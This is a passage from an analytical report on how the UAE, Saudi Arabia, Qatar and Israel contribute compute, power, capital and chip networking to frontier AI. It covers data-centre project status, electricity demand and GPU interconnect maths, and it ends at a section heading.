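# The Gulf States and Israel in Frontier AI: Computing Power, Chips, Capital and Security Governance

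## Which parts of frontier AI do the Gulf states and Israel supply?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar supply data-centre sites, electricity and money for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and Israel supplies chip engineering. None of the four develops the leading models, and all of them buy processors and access to models, mostly from American companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how few suppliers each part of the industry has, includes 164 frontier models in its sample for 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and the rest of the world 17.

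Developers make these models with compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts text or other data well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inference means running the finished model for its users.

### From chip design to the user

The supply chain starts with a chip designer, whose engineers use specialised software to produce the plan for a processor. For most frontier models that processor is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all American, as the main designers, with Nvidia in the lead. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of AI processors, evidently Nvidia's, at about 86 percent.

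Manufacturers turn the design into hardware. Taiwan produces 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, by Akimitsu's figures, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins the two. Server makers such as Dell then build the GPUs into racks. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack with 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of land, building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

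Israel contributes to the frontier AI supply chain most directly through networking, the cables, switches and special chips that connect server racks so that they work like one very large computer. Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of this equipment, in 2020 and has kept a large engineering workforce in the country.

The data centre uses connected racks, land, cooling and electricity to provide computing time, which cloud companies typically sell by the GPU-hour. Engineers measure its size by IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses. IT load is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), with 1 GW equal to 1,000 MW. A data centre's host state is the state where it is located. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, but slow grid connections constrain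 expansion there. Akimitsu notes that a new American power plant now typically waits about five years for a connection, compared with less than two in 2008.

All of these steps need capital. In the Gulf, it comes largely from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that invest oil and gas revenue in exchange for shares or future income. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, a January 2026 analysis by Ilan Zalayat published by the Israeli security institute INSS, puts the sovereign wealth of the ruling families of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar at roughly $3.5 trillion.

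Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use compute, data and researchers' work to produce model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their compute from cloud companies rather than owning large data centres, so a data centre in another country can matter to them.

In deployment, the developer or a cloud company runs the model and sells its answers to firms, governments and individuals, by subscription or by the volume of text processed. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Emirati state oil company ADNOC agreed with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi firm G42 on 2 November 2026 to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production. In that deal the UAE is a customer for American AI, though it also hosts and finances the industry.

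American law applies to most of this chain because American companies design the processors. An export licence is US government permission to ship a controlled item, such as an advanced GPU, to a named buyer abroad. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* identifies the two fears that have dominated discussion of such sales to the Gulf. One is diversion, in which licensed chips are moved to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. The other is remote access, in which the chips stay where they are but someone in another country, in this case China, uses them over a network.

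### Why a frontier model needs thousands of GPUs and steady power

A large model does not fit on one GPU. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on Nvidia H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Holding the weights alone takes eleven H100s, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results.

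Time is the larger obstacle. Meta used 16,384 H100s (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). The original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A job that keeps 16,384 GPUs busy for 95 days would take a single GPU more than four thousand years.

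So developers split the work. In the simplest arrangement, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, runs a different batch of data through it, compares the prediction with the real data and calculates how each weight should change. The groups then exchange these corrections over the network and average them, and every copy applies the same change. A run consists of a great many such rounds, and no group can start the next one until the corrections have arrived, so a slow link leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Developers therefore build special networks and put the chips close together. They can spread a run over several sites, but then the traffic between sites is the slow step.

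AI data centres have grown considerably since Llama 3.1. In mid-2026 the largest one known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 GW and a capital cost of $35 billion. The IT load of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Lee calculated in December 2025 that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Developers use the extra capacity for larger training runs and for more experiments beforehand.

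A training run needs uninterrupted electricity. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, but a power cut still loses them the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. Runs have also grown longer. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues.

The load is unsteady because all the GPUs calculate together and then wait together. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) describe swings from peak to idle within milliseconds, steep enough to disturb voltage and frequency and to damage transformers and generators on the wider grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explains that when one training job occupies most of a cluster, these swings add up across the whole site. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced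 by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines how slower fluctuations can set off oscillations among the generators. To reduce the swings, Jensen and colleagues put energy storage in the racks, while the 100 MW cluster's operators had software draw extra power during the pauses, which wastes some electricity but smooths demand. A host state therefore needs both plenty of generation and a grid that can handle these fluctuations.

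A single inference request needs far fewer GPUs than a training run, and an operator can send it to another site. Distance to the user matters more for inference than for training because it adds delay.

### Which state does what

The table gives each state's main role at each step as of autumn 2026. "Customer" under chip design means the state's companies buy finished processors from the designers. A dash means the state has no notable role.

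| State | Chip design | Manufacture | Networking | Data centres and power | Capital | Model development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Customer | Investor | Customer | Host | Investor | Researcher | Customer |
| Saudi Arabia | Customer | – | Customer | Host | Investor | Researcher | Customer |
| Qatar | Customer | – | Customer | Host | Investor | Researcher | Customer |
| Israel | Supplier and customer | – | Supplier | Host | – | Researcher | Customer |
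| Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Customer; Oman also a small supplier | Oman: supplier (planned) | Customer | Host | Investor (Kuwait) | – | Customer |

The UAE has the longest list of institutions. G42, founded in 2018 (Soliman, 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*), is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed. It leads the country's largest data-centre project, a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment company for AI, was founded in 2024. The government's Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models. The entry under manufacture refers to an older stake in GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that does not produce the leading AI processors.

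Saudi Arabia has concentrated most of its AI effort in Humain, a state-owned company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded in May 2025. Humain develops an Arabic model called ALLaM. Qatar followed on a smaller scale, setting up its national AI company, Qai, at the end of 2025, although the Qatar Computing Research Institute had already built a language model called Fanar.

The countries in the last row of the table contribute in different ways. Amazon has run data centres in Bahrain since 2019. Kuwait's sovereign fund joined an international AI infrastructure partnership in June 2025, whose members include MGX, BlackRock and Microsoft. Oman has focused on chips instead of large data centres. Soliman lists a first design company, two finished designs and plans for a plant to assemble and test semiconductors.

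These differences largely follow from what each state had before AI. Oil and gas gave the Gulf monarchies state-controlled capital and cheap electricity, and the larger states have more electricity than their people use. They also have empty land and governments that can approve projects with little argument. Submarine cables between Europe, Asia and Africa pass close by, which helps with inference for users abroad. But Zalayat describes an acute shortage of engineers that forces them to recruit foreigners, who may leave in a crisis. Summer heat of around fifty degrees Celsius also means that cooling takes a lot of power and desalinated water. Israel's position is nearly the reverse. Its universities, army technology units and the research centres of foreign chip companies have produced several generations of chip engineers, but it has little spare land or power and no sovereign fund of Gulf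 size. Money explains much of the remaining difference among the smaller monarchies. Oman's economy, at about $105 billion in 2025, is a twelfth the size of Saudi Arabia's. Kuwait is the exception because it has the capital, and Soliman points instead to a political system that moves more cautiously on large technological bets.

None of these states has a substitute for American processors. Chinese firms such as Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud equipment and services in the Gulf, often more cheaply, but the GPUs for the largest projects come from Nvidia and AMD. Soliman argues that the true constraint on AI will be energy rather than chips. That is plausible for the United States, where there is a queue for grid connections. In the Gulf, chips look like the tighter constraint for now, because power is available but the processors need Washington's permission. Rich states can afford more expensive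 GPUs, but money cannot make up for a refused licence. The Gulf's energy advantage also has limits at the scale now planned. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the Abu Dhabi campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government has been revising the plan since the Iran war.

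### Wasil's claim about host states

Discussion of AI governance (the rules, standards and agreements about how people develop and use AI) had centred on the United States and China. Shortly before Donald Trump's second term began, Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Center for International Governance Innovation, claimed in the Atlantic Council's *Advancing US national security through Middle East AI negotiations* that nations with leading data centres "will wield disproportionate influence over global AI governance dialogues". Wasil was more cautious about Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Israel, writing that they "might" play a growing role as they invest in advanced infrastructure, and did not include Qatar in the argument.

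Wasil's first reason is that suitable data centres are scarce. The United States dominates the data-centre market, but most of its existing centres are of little use for developing advanced AI. The computation required for training and inference is growing exponentially, so the most advanced models will need new sites, and a state that builds them will have facilities that developers cannot easily find elsewhere.

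The other reason concerns model weights, which a thief could take during training, when the system constantly updates and stores them, or during inference, through indirect signals from the running machine. A hostile state with stolen weights could retrain the model for harmful purposes or speed up its own research. Host states must therefore guard their data centres against both outsiders and insiders. Wasil presents this as a responsibility and does not explain how it gives host states influence. Presumably, anyone who wants the weights to be safe has to agree on the safeguards with the host government.

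The essay advised Washington to begin with three-way talks with the UAE and Israel on securing data centres and protecting model weights. Saudi Arabia, which had no diplomatic relations with Israel, could join later, through quiet contacts if necessary.

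## How much computing power is the Gulf building, and how much is running?

The two largest AI building plans in the Gulf are a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and the 3 GW of data centres that Humain, the Saudi state company, wants to have by 2030. In October 2026, a little over 1 GW of this 8 GW was under construction, and much less was running. The exact amount running is not public, because Humain has not said how large its newest AI system is and OpenAI has not named the Emirati data centres that run its models.

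### Four stages

A megawatt figure for a data centre can refer to any of four stages. A project is announced when a company or government has only stated its size, and financed or contracted when somebody has signed for money, chips or floor space. It is built when the halls, power supply and computers are in place, and operating when customers' work runs on them. The stages can come out of order, as in Abu Dhabi, where construction of the largest site has preceded a lease. The table shows each project's progress as of the date in the last column. A dash means no reported progress at that stage.

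| Project | Announced | Financed or contracted | Built | Operating | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part of the Abu Dhabi campus | 1 GW | Partners agreed on roles; OpenAI's lease reportedly unsigned | Under construction; first 200 MW almost finished | No start reported | Oct 2026 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | – | – | – | Sept 2026 |
| Microsoft, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW | 200 MW | Under construction | – | Sept 2026 |
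| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First system | First system | First system, size unpublished | Aug 2026 |
| Humain with Nvidia | 84 MW | 14 MW; the other 70 MW awaits final agreements | – | – | Oct 2026 |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 360 MW (first phase) | Up to 50 MW, preliminary | 100 MW under construction | – | Oct 2026 |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | – | – | – | Nov 2025 |
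| Hexagon, Riyadh (Saudi government) | 480 MW | – | Foundation stone laid | – | Jan 2026 |
| All Saudi data centres, AI and other | – | – | – | 467 MW | Q1 2026 |

Humain's projects count towards its 3 GW target, so adding them to it would count them twice.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for a ten-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, that G42 would run with American companies. A week later, six companies announced the first project on the site, a 1 GW cluster named Stargate UAE. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the Emirati president's website, lists the companies' roles. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company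 Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is a partner without a stated role. The first 200 MW were to go live in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the same figures and adds that the UAE would invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

Reports use "first phase" for both the 1 GW cluster and its first 200 MW, which makes the project look further along than it is. They also disagree about how much capacity the quoted price covers. The UAE's AI minister said in January 2026 that the campus would cost more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion in spring 2025, according to Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. That article applies the sum to 5 GW, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times gives $30 billion for the 1 GW cluster alone. Only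 the 1 GW reading is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI site costs $32 billion per gigawatt, and The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts a gigawatt at $50 billion or more with servers. At those rates, 5 GW would cost between $160 billion and $250 billion.

The first phase is now expected one quarter late but still within the year first promised, a modest delay for a site of this size in a country at war. In December 2025 Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, expected it in the third quarter of 2026. In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By early September Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the data centres,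 had told Bloomberg it was aiming for the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg report published in Arabic in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

Three October sources do not confirm that the 200 MW are running. On 8 October, El Colombiano described them as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company saying work had never stopped. On 26 October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described the start as yet to come, but it relied on Khazna's statement to Bloomberg and so adds no new evidence. A day later, Zanon called the first phase's progress unclear.

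OpenAI's models already run on GPUs inside the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), from 2 November, reports that an Abu Dhabi government pilot uses them to process food-import rules and runs them in Emirati data centres. The article does not name the data centres. Such a pilot needs only a few GPUs, which any existing site could house, so it is weak evidence that the new cluster has started running.

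The larger doubt is whether OpenAI will become a tenant. It was to take 20 percent of the campus, the 1 GW known as Stargate UAE. In mid-September The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease and that the deal seemed to have stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper, but it told Reuters that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE. Al-Eqtisadiah adds that OpenAI has cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites and that the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. The four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November concern the use of its models. The partnership therefore continues, but an announcement that OpenAI will operate a cluster does not oblige it to pay for one.

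The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (cloud companies with very large data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its release that the two governments would also jointly check customers' identities. An Emirati ministry or bank would therefore rent computing time or pay to use a model through one of these companies. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the cluster would let every government agency and business in the country connect its data to the most advanced models.

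The partners mostly describe using the computing power for inference. Their announcements stress quick responses for people within 3,200 km, an area with nearly half the world's population. Light in an optical fibre covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds, short enough for almost any use. In a May 2026 speech, the ambassador said the infrastructure could "serve" half the world's population, but the figure only counts the people living within that radius. Whether it can serve them depends on how many GPUs are available and who pays for them.

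The other 4 GW are still only planned. Reuters' sources expect the government to spread them over several sites because of the Iranian attacks, while the first gigawatt goes ahead at its current site. Separately, Microsoft made a deal for a 200 MW data centre in Abu Dhabi in late 2025, and construction has begun.

### Humain's sites, owners and tenants

Saudi Arabia's programme consists of many smaller contracts under one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, originally owned Humain. On 1 November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent, leaving PIF with 51 percent. Arab News reports that Aramco is contributing about SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. At $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the cash would pay for roughly 50 to 80 MW. Humain's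 full 3 GW would cost about $95 billion to $150 billion, so the company needs lenders and tenants.

The company's targets have risen faster than its contracts. Arab News' *Saudi data center capacity expands sixfold since Vision 2030 launch*, from April 2026, reported a target of 1.8 GW by 2030. By October, according to EnterpriseAM, the company was aiming for 1.7 GW as early as 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

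On 31 August 2026 Humain, AMD and Cisco said that a new system with AMD's MI355X GPUs was running in Saudi Arabia. Their statement, as reported by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, mentions up to 1 GW by 2030 but does not give the working system's megawatts or number of GPUs.

In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain announced plans for up to 500 MW over five years, beginning with 18,000 GPUs. In October 2026 they announced up to 84 MW. The first 14 MW, about 6,000 current-generation Blackwell GPUs, would start in the fourth quarter of 2026 and serve Humain's own cloud customers. The other 70 MW, about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs, would follow from mid-2027, with 50 MW of it for an American client the companies did not name. The National reports that the 70 MW remain subject to final agreements, which suggests that only the first 14 MW are firm.

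At Oxagon, the industrial district of the new city Neom, Humain is developing a campus with DataVolt, which will own and operate the site. The first phase is designed for 360 MW. Work began around September 2026 and covers 100 MW so far. The AI cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary framework for up to half of that, to be delivered in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027. According to EnterpriseAM, Nebius is Humain's first named international anchor customer.

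Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced a 500 MW data centre with Humain in November 2025. Nothing in the October announcement indicates that xAI is the unnamed American client in the Nvidia plan, so the 500 MW stay in the first column of the table.

Humain has also begun to borrow, signing agreements in November 2026 for up to SR2.5 billion ($667 million) from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. These were the first binding deals under a January framework that covered 250 MW. According to Arab News, up to SR1.1 billion is for GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW, and up to SR1.4 billion is for substations, transmission and grid connections that could later carry 1 GW. Grid equipment for 1 GW costs much less than the computers that would use it, so a large connected capacity is weak evidence of how many chips there are.

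Judging by the published contracts, the 2027 target looks out of reach. The Nvidia plan and the Nebius framework would total 134 MW if both go through in full, less than a tenth of 1.7 GW. The AMD system would add an unknown amount. Amazon has promised up to 50 MW in the country's first AI zone, but only by 2028.

### Where the figure of 467 MW comes from

News reports often put Saudi Arabia's data-centre capacity at 467 MW, a figure that comes from the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The ministry's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026), published on 5 May, gives operational capacity as 68 MW in 2021, 440 MW in 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. The total covers more than 60 data centres of every kind, including those that store bank records or host websites. The average site is smaller than 8 MW, and few could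 hold a large AI cluster. The ministry does not say how much of the total serves AI or whether the figure refers to IT load.

The figure became less clear when the same ministry repeated it in August. *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) dropped the word "operational" and dated the sixfold growth from the launch of Vision 2030, the national reform plan of 2016, whereas the May release had measured it from 2021.

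Press coverage of Hexagon, a data centre for the Saudi government's data and AI authority, could lead readers to mistake a planned site for a running one. Saudi Gazette's *Foundation stone laid for Hexagon, world's largest government data center, in Riyadh* (2026) reported the foundation-stone ceremony on 1 January. The next day, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia enters global race for hyperscale data centers* (2026) described the "launch" of a data centre of up to 480 MW. Counting that launch as an opening would more than double the figure for national capacity.

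Qatar and Kuwait are far behind Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In December 2025, Qatar's national AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield for projects in Qatar and abroad. At the costs above, the whole sum would buy about 0.4 to 0.6 GW of data centre capacity. In March 2025, Microsoft and Kuwait's government announced plans for a cloud region in Kuwait.

### From megawatts to chips

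Humain's Nvidia plan gives both power and GPU numbers, so it allows a conversion:

- 14,000 kW ÷ 6,000 Blackwell GPUs = about 2.3 kW per GPU
- 70,000 kW ÷ 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs = about 3.3 kW per GPU

These figures are well above what the chip itself draws because every GPU needs other equipment around it. Nvidia sells Blackwell B300 GPUs in servers of eight. Its own version of that server draws roughly 14 kW, or 1.75 kW per GPU, including ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Six thousand GPUs fill 750 such servers, which need about 10.5 MW. The remaining 3.5 MW of the 14 MW must cover switches and storage, and perhaps cooling or a reserve. It is unclear from the companies' published numbers whether the 14 MW is the IT load or the draw of the whole building.

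The same ratio gives rough estimates for other projects. At 2.3 kW per GPU, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would run about 86,000 Blackwell GPUs, and the full 1 GW about 430,000. Humain's 2025 plan for 500 MW would run about 214,000, consistent with Nvidia's promise of hundreds of thousands of chips. Humain's first batch of 18,000 GPUs would need about 42 MW.

A Vera Rubin GPU needs more power than a Blackwell but does more calculations per watt, so a megawatt installed in 2027 provides more compute than one installed in 2026. It is therefore better to compare sites with different chips in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site is 1.1 GW for the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kW per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the Abu Dhabi cluster's 200 MW equals about 127,000 H100s, nearly eight times the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1. Humain's first 14 MW equals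 about 9,000, a little over half of Meta's cluster. The Abu Dhabi cluster could therefore train a large model if its tenants chose to, while Humain's first batch is a commercial cloud of moderate size.

### From megawatts to electricity demand

A data centre that draws 200 MW all year uses 200 MW × 8,760 hours, or 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). One that draws 1 GW uses 8.8 TWh, and one that draws 5 GW uses 43.8 TWh. Zanon, citing the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the UAE's total electricity demand in 2025 at 173 TWh, including 3 TWh for data centres.

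The first 200 MW would thus add 1 percent to national demand, the whole of Stargate UAE 5 percent, and the full campus 25 percent. The 25 percent figure matches the "quarter of current demand" in reports about the campus, so that estimate is evidently based on a constant draw of 5 GW. The first 200 MW alone would raise the data-centre industry's consumption by more than half from its 2025 level.

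Actual use could be higher or lower. If the 5 GW covers only the IT load and cooling adds 30 percent, a reasonable guess for a hot climate, the campus would need power equal to about a third of current demand. It would use less if the GPUs were idle part of the time.

### The Gulf's share of world capacity

No public count covers AI data centres alone in every country, but electricity use by all data centres gives an upper limit. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030, as reported in UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*, the Chinese edition of its article on the ADNOC deal. The UAE's 3 TWh is 0.6 percent of the 2025 total. Saudi Arabia's 440 MW would have used 3.9 TWh, or 0.8 percent, if run at full load all year. Together, the two largest Gulf markets used at most 1.4 percent of the world total.

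Their share of AI capacity was probably smaller, since no Gulf operator had reported a running AI site of even 100 MW. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would raise that share noticeably. The world total of 485 TWh equals an average draw of 55 GW. If AI accounts for a third of that, which is an assumption, 200 MW would be about 1 percent of world AI capacity.

The Gulf's projected share of the world total in 2030 depends almost entirely on whether one counts all planned capacity or only projects under construction. Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus and Humain's 3 GW would use 70 TWh in a full year, about 7 percent of the projected world total. This assumes that Abu Dhabi finishes its campus by 2030, but it has given no completion date. The projects under construction in October 2026, about 1.3 GW, would account for 1.2 percent. S&P Global reports that Humain alone hopes to handle about 6 percent of the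 world's AI workload.

The April article in Arab News credited Humain with a plan for 100 GW of AI compute by 2026. That figure is a mistake, since it is nearly twice the 55 GW that all the world's data centres together drew on average in 2025.

The largest American site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX took over with xAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked it first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 MW. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports more than 1.2 GW after the site was connected to the public grid, and plans for 1.7 GW. American figures need the same caution as Gulf ones, because the utility did not confirm how much power was available at once, and it is unclear how much of Musk's installed equipment around Memphis is running.

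The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be about a fifth of the capacity Epoch AI measured at Colossus 2. The complete Stargate UAE would match that capacity, but the American site may well have grown by then. Official descriptions of the Abu Dhabi campus as the largest outside the United States refer to its planned 5 GW.

### What cheap power and fast permits are worth

The Gulf's cheap energy is worth less to American companies than its capital or quick construction. At 1 GW, each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves about $88 million a year. If Gulf power is three cents cheaper than the alternative, the saving is about $260 million a year. The buildings and chips cost $35 billion, or $7 billion a year over five years, so even a generous discount on electricity lowers the total bill by only a few percent.

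Early access to power matters more, because expensive chips earn nothing until they have it. This gives the Gulf an advantage over American sites, which face a long queue for the grid. But a determined American developer can get around the queue, as Colossus 2 shows. It began operating in January 2026 on gas turbines, about eleven months before its grid connection. Environmental and civil rights groups threatened to sue over 27 turbines that they said lacked permits, and campaigners later filed a federal lawsuit. In November state regulators upheld the permit for 41 turbines. Skidmore also reports that the company agreed to remove 69 turbines within a year. Legal challenges and local anger, which a Gulf government would hardly allow, did not stop the site from becoming the largest in the world.

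Heat offsets part of the Gulf's energy advantage. Data centres need the most cooling in summer, when demand for air conditioning is also highest. At night, they need batteries, gas or nuclear power in place of solar. The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant has a capacity of just over 5 GW and supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. The full campus would need nearly all of that output, which existing customers already use. The UAE is therefore adding gas, solar and battery plants. The limits on buying green power that Zanon describes could be a problem for companies with climate targets.

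Each new plant also needs transformers, substations and lines, and the whole industry is ordering them at once. Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant for the region, told EnterpriseAM that supply problems, many caused by the volume of construction worldwide, had delayed some projects. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has caused further delays. Getting chips has become easier for Abu Dhabi since July 2026, when the US government allowed G42 and American companies in the UAE to buy advanced GPUs without a licence.

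Gok warned against treating the Iran war as the only risk, or even the main one, because foreign companies also want to know whether Gulf data centres can find enough customers. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build data halls and supply power, but that without long commitments from Western cloud companies they risk owning high-tech property with no servers in it. Khazna replied to such doubts that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, though a signed lease for the first gigawatt would be stronger evidence.

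The two countries have handled this risk in opposite ways. Abu Dhabi, which has ample state money and is eager to be early, is building before its main tenant, OpenAI, has committed, and will have idle halls if OpenAI takes less than planned. In Saudi Arabia, Humain says it will sign customers first and then borrow against their contracts. This protects the company from empty buildings, but it makes the 3 GW depend on agreements that are still small and mostly preliminary: up to 50 MW for Nebius and 50 MW for an unnamed client.

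## What do Israel's chip engineers and data centres contribute?

Israel's main contribution to frontier AI is the equipment that connects thousands of GPUs into one machine, much of which Nvidia's engineers design there. Other teams in the country design processors for Amazon, make older kinds of chips and build instruments that inspect new ones. Most of these teams work for American companies, so the Israeli state has little say over what they produce. Israel itself has little computing power. At the end of November 2026, roughly 10,000 GPUs served AI users inside the country, and the government wanted 300,000.

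### Why GPUs have to exchange results

After each round of training, the GPUs average their corrections to the model's weights, a step engineers call an all-reduce. Without it, the copies of the model would diverge. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such communication takes a significant share of training time and sometimes becomes the main bottleneck.

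One common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. Suppose there are N of them, each with M gigabytes of corrections cut into N equal pieces. At every step, each GPU passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 steps, each GPU holds one piece that contains everybody's total. The finished pieces then travel round the ring for another N − 1 steps, until every GPU has all of them. By then each GPU has sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size M/N. Dividing by the bandwidth B of the link between neighbours gives the transmission time, as in *GADGET* (2022):

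time ≈ 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B

Take M as 100 GB, the corrections for a model of 50 billion weights at two bytes each. With four GPUs, each one sends 150 GB. With a thousand, each sends 199.8 GB, and the amount never quite reaches 200 GB however many join. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a current link of InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers, at 50 GB per second and a doubled link at 100 GB per second. With many GPUs, then:

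- 200 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = about 4 seconds
- 200 GB ÷ 100 GB/s = about 2 seconds

If the GPUs calculate for ten seconds between exchanges, a four-second wait leaves them idle for 29 percent of the time and a two-second wait for 17 percent. At a site that cost $35 billion, each percentage point of idle time wastes about $350 million of equipment.

Real runs usually wait less than this because the calculation and the exchange overlap. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Llama 4 models. The averaging between copies of the model moves the most data, but it often happens while the GPUs are still calculating. GPUs that share a single layer must exchange results mid-calculation, so their traffic is much harder to overlap with other work. Splitting the model also reduces how much each GPU has to average. If 128 GPUs share one copy of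 Llama 3.1 405B, each has only about 6 GB of corrections to average, which takes a quarter of a second at 50 GB/s.

The formula also leaves out the fixed delay at every step. A ring of 16,384 GPUs needs almost 33,000 steps, so a delay of ten microseconds per step would add a third of a second. The delay grows with distance. In Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack.

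*FCDP* (2026) measured how much a poor network slows training. Sixteen GPUs training a model of 10 billion weights processed 14.1 samples a second over a link of 100 gigabits per second, but only 2.4 over an ordinary 10-gigabit link. The faster link used remote direct memory access, in which the network card writes straight into another machine's memory. When the GPUs used InfiniBand with ordinary internet protocols instead, they processed 4.1 samples a second, so the card and its software matter as well as the cable. The cluster was small, and its training method fetched the weights over the network twice in every round, which makes it more sensitive to a slow link than plain averaging is.

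Better software can cut transmission time only up to a point. According to *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), Patarasuk and colleagues proved in 2009 that the ring already makes the best possible use of bandwidth. One way round that limit is to have the network do some of the arithmetic. In *NetReduce* (2020), the switch adds up the corrections as they pass through, so each machine sends its data once and receives the total. This roughly halves the transmission time, to 2 seconds in the first example. Mellanox, the Israeli company that led the InfiniBand market, was already selling switches with this function before Nvidia bought the company.

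### What Nvidia bought with Mellanox

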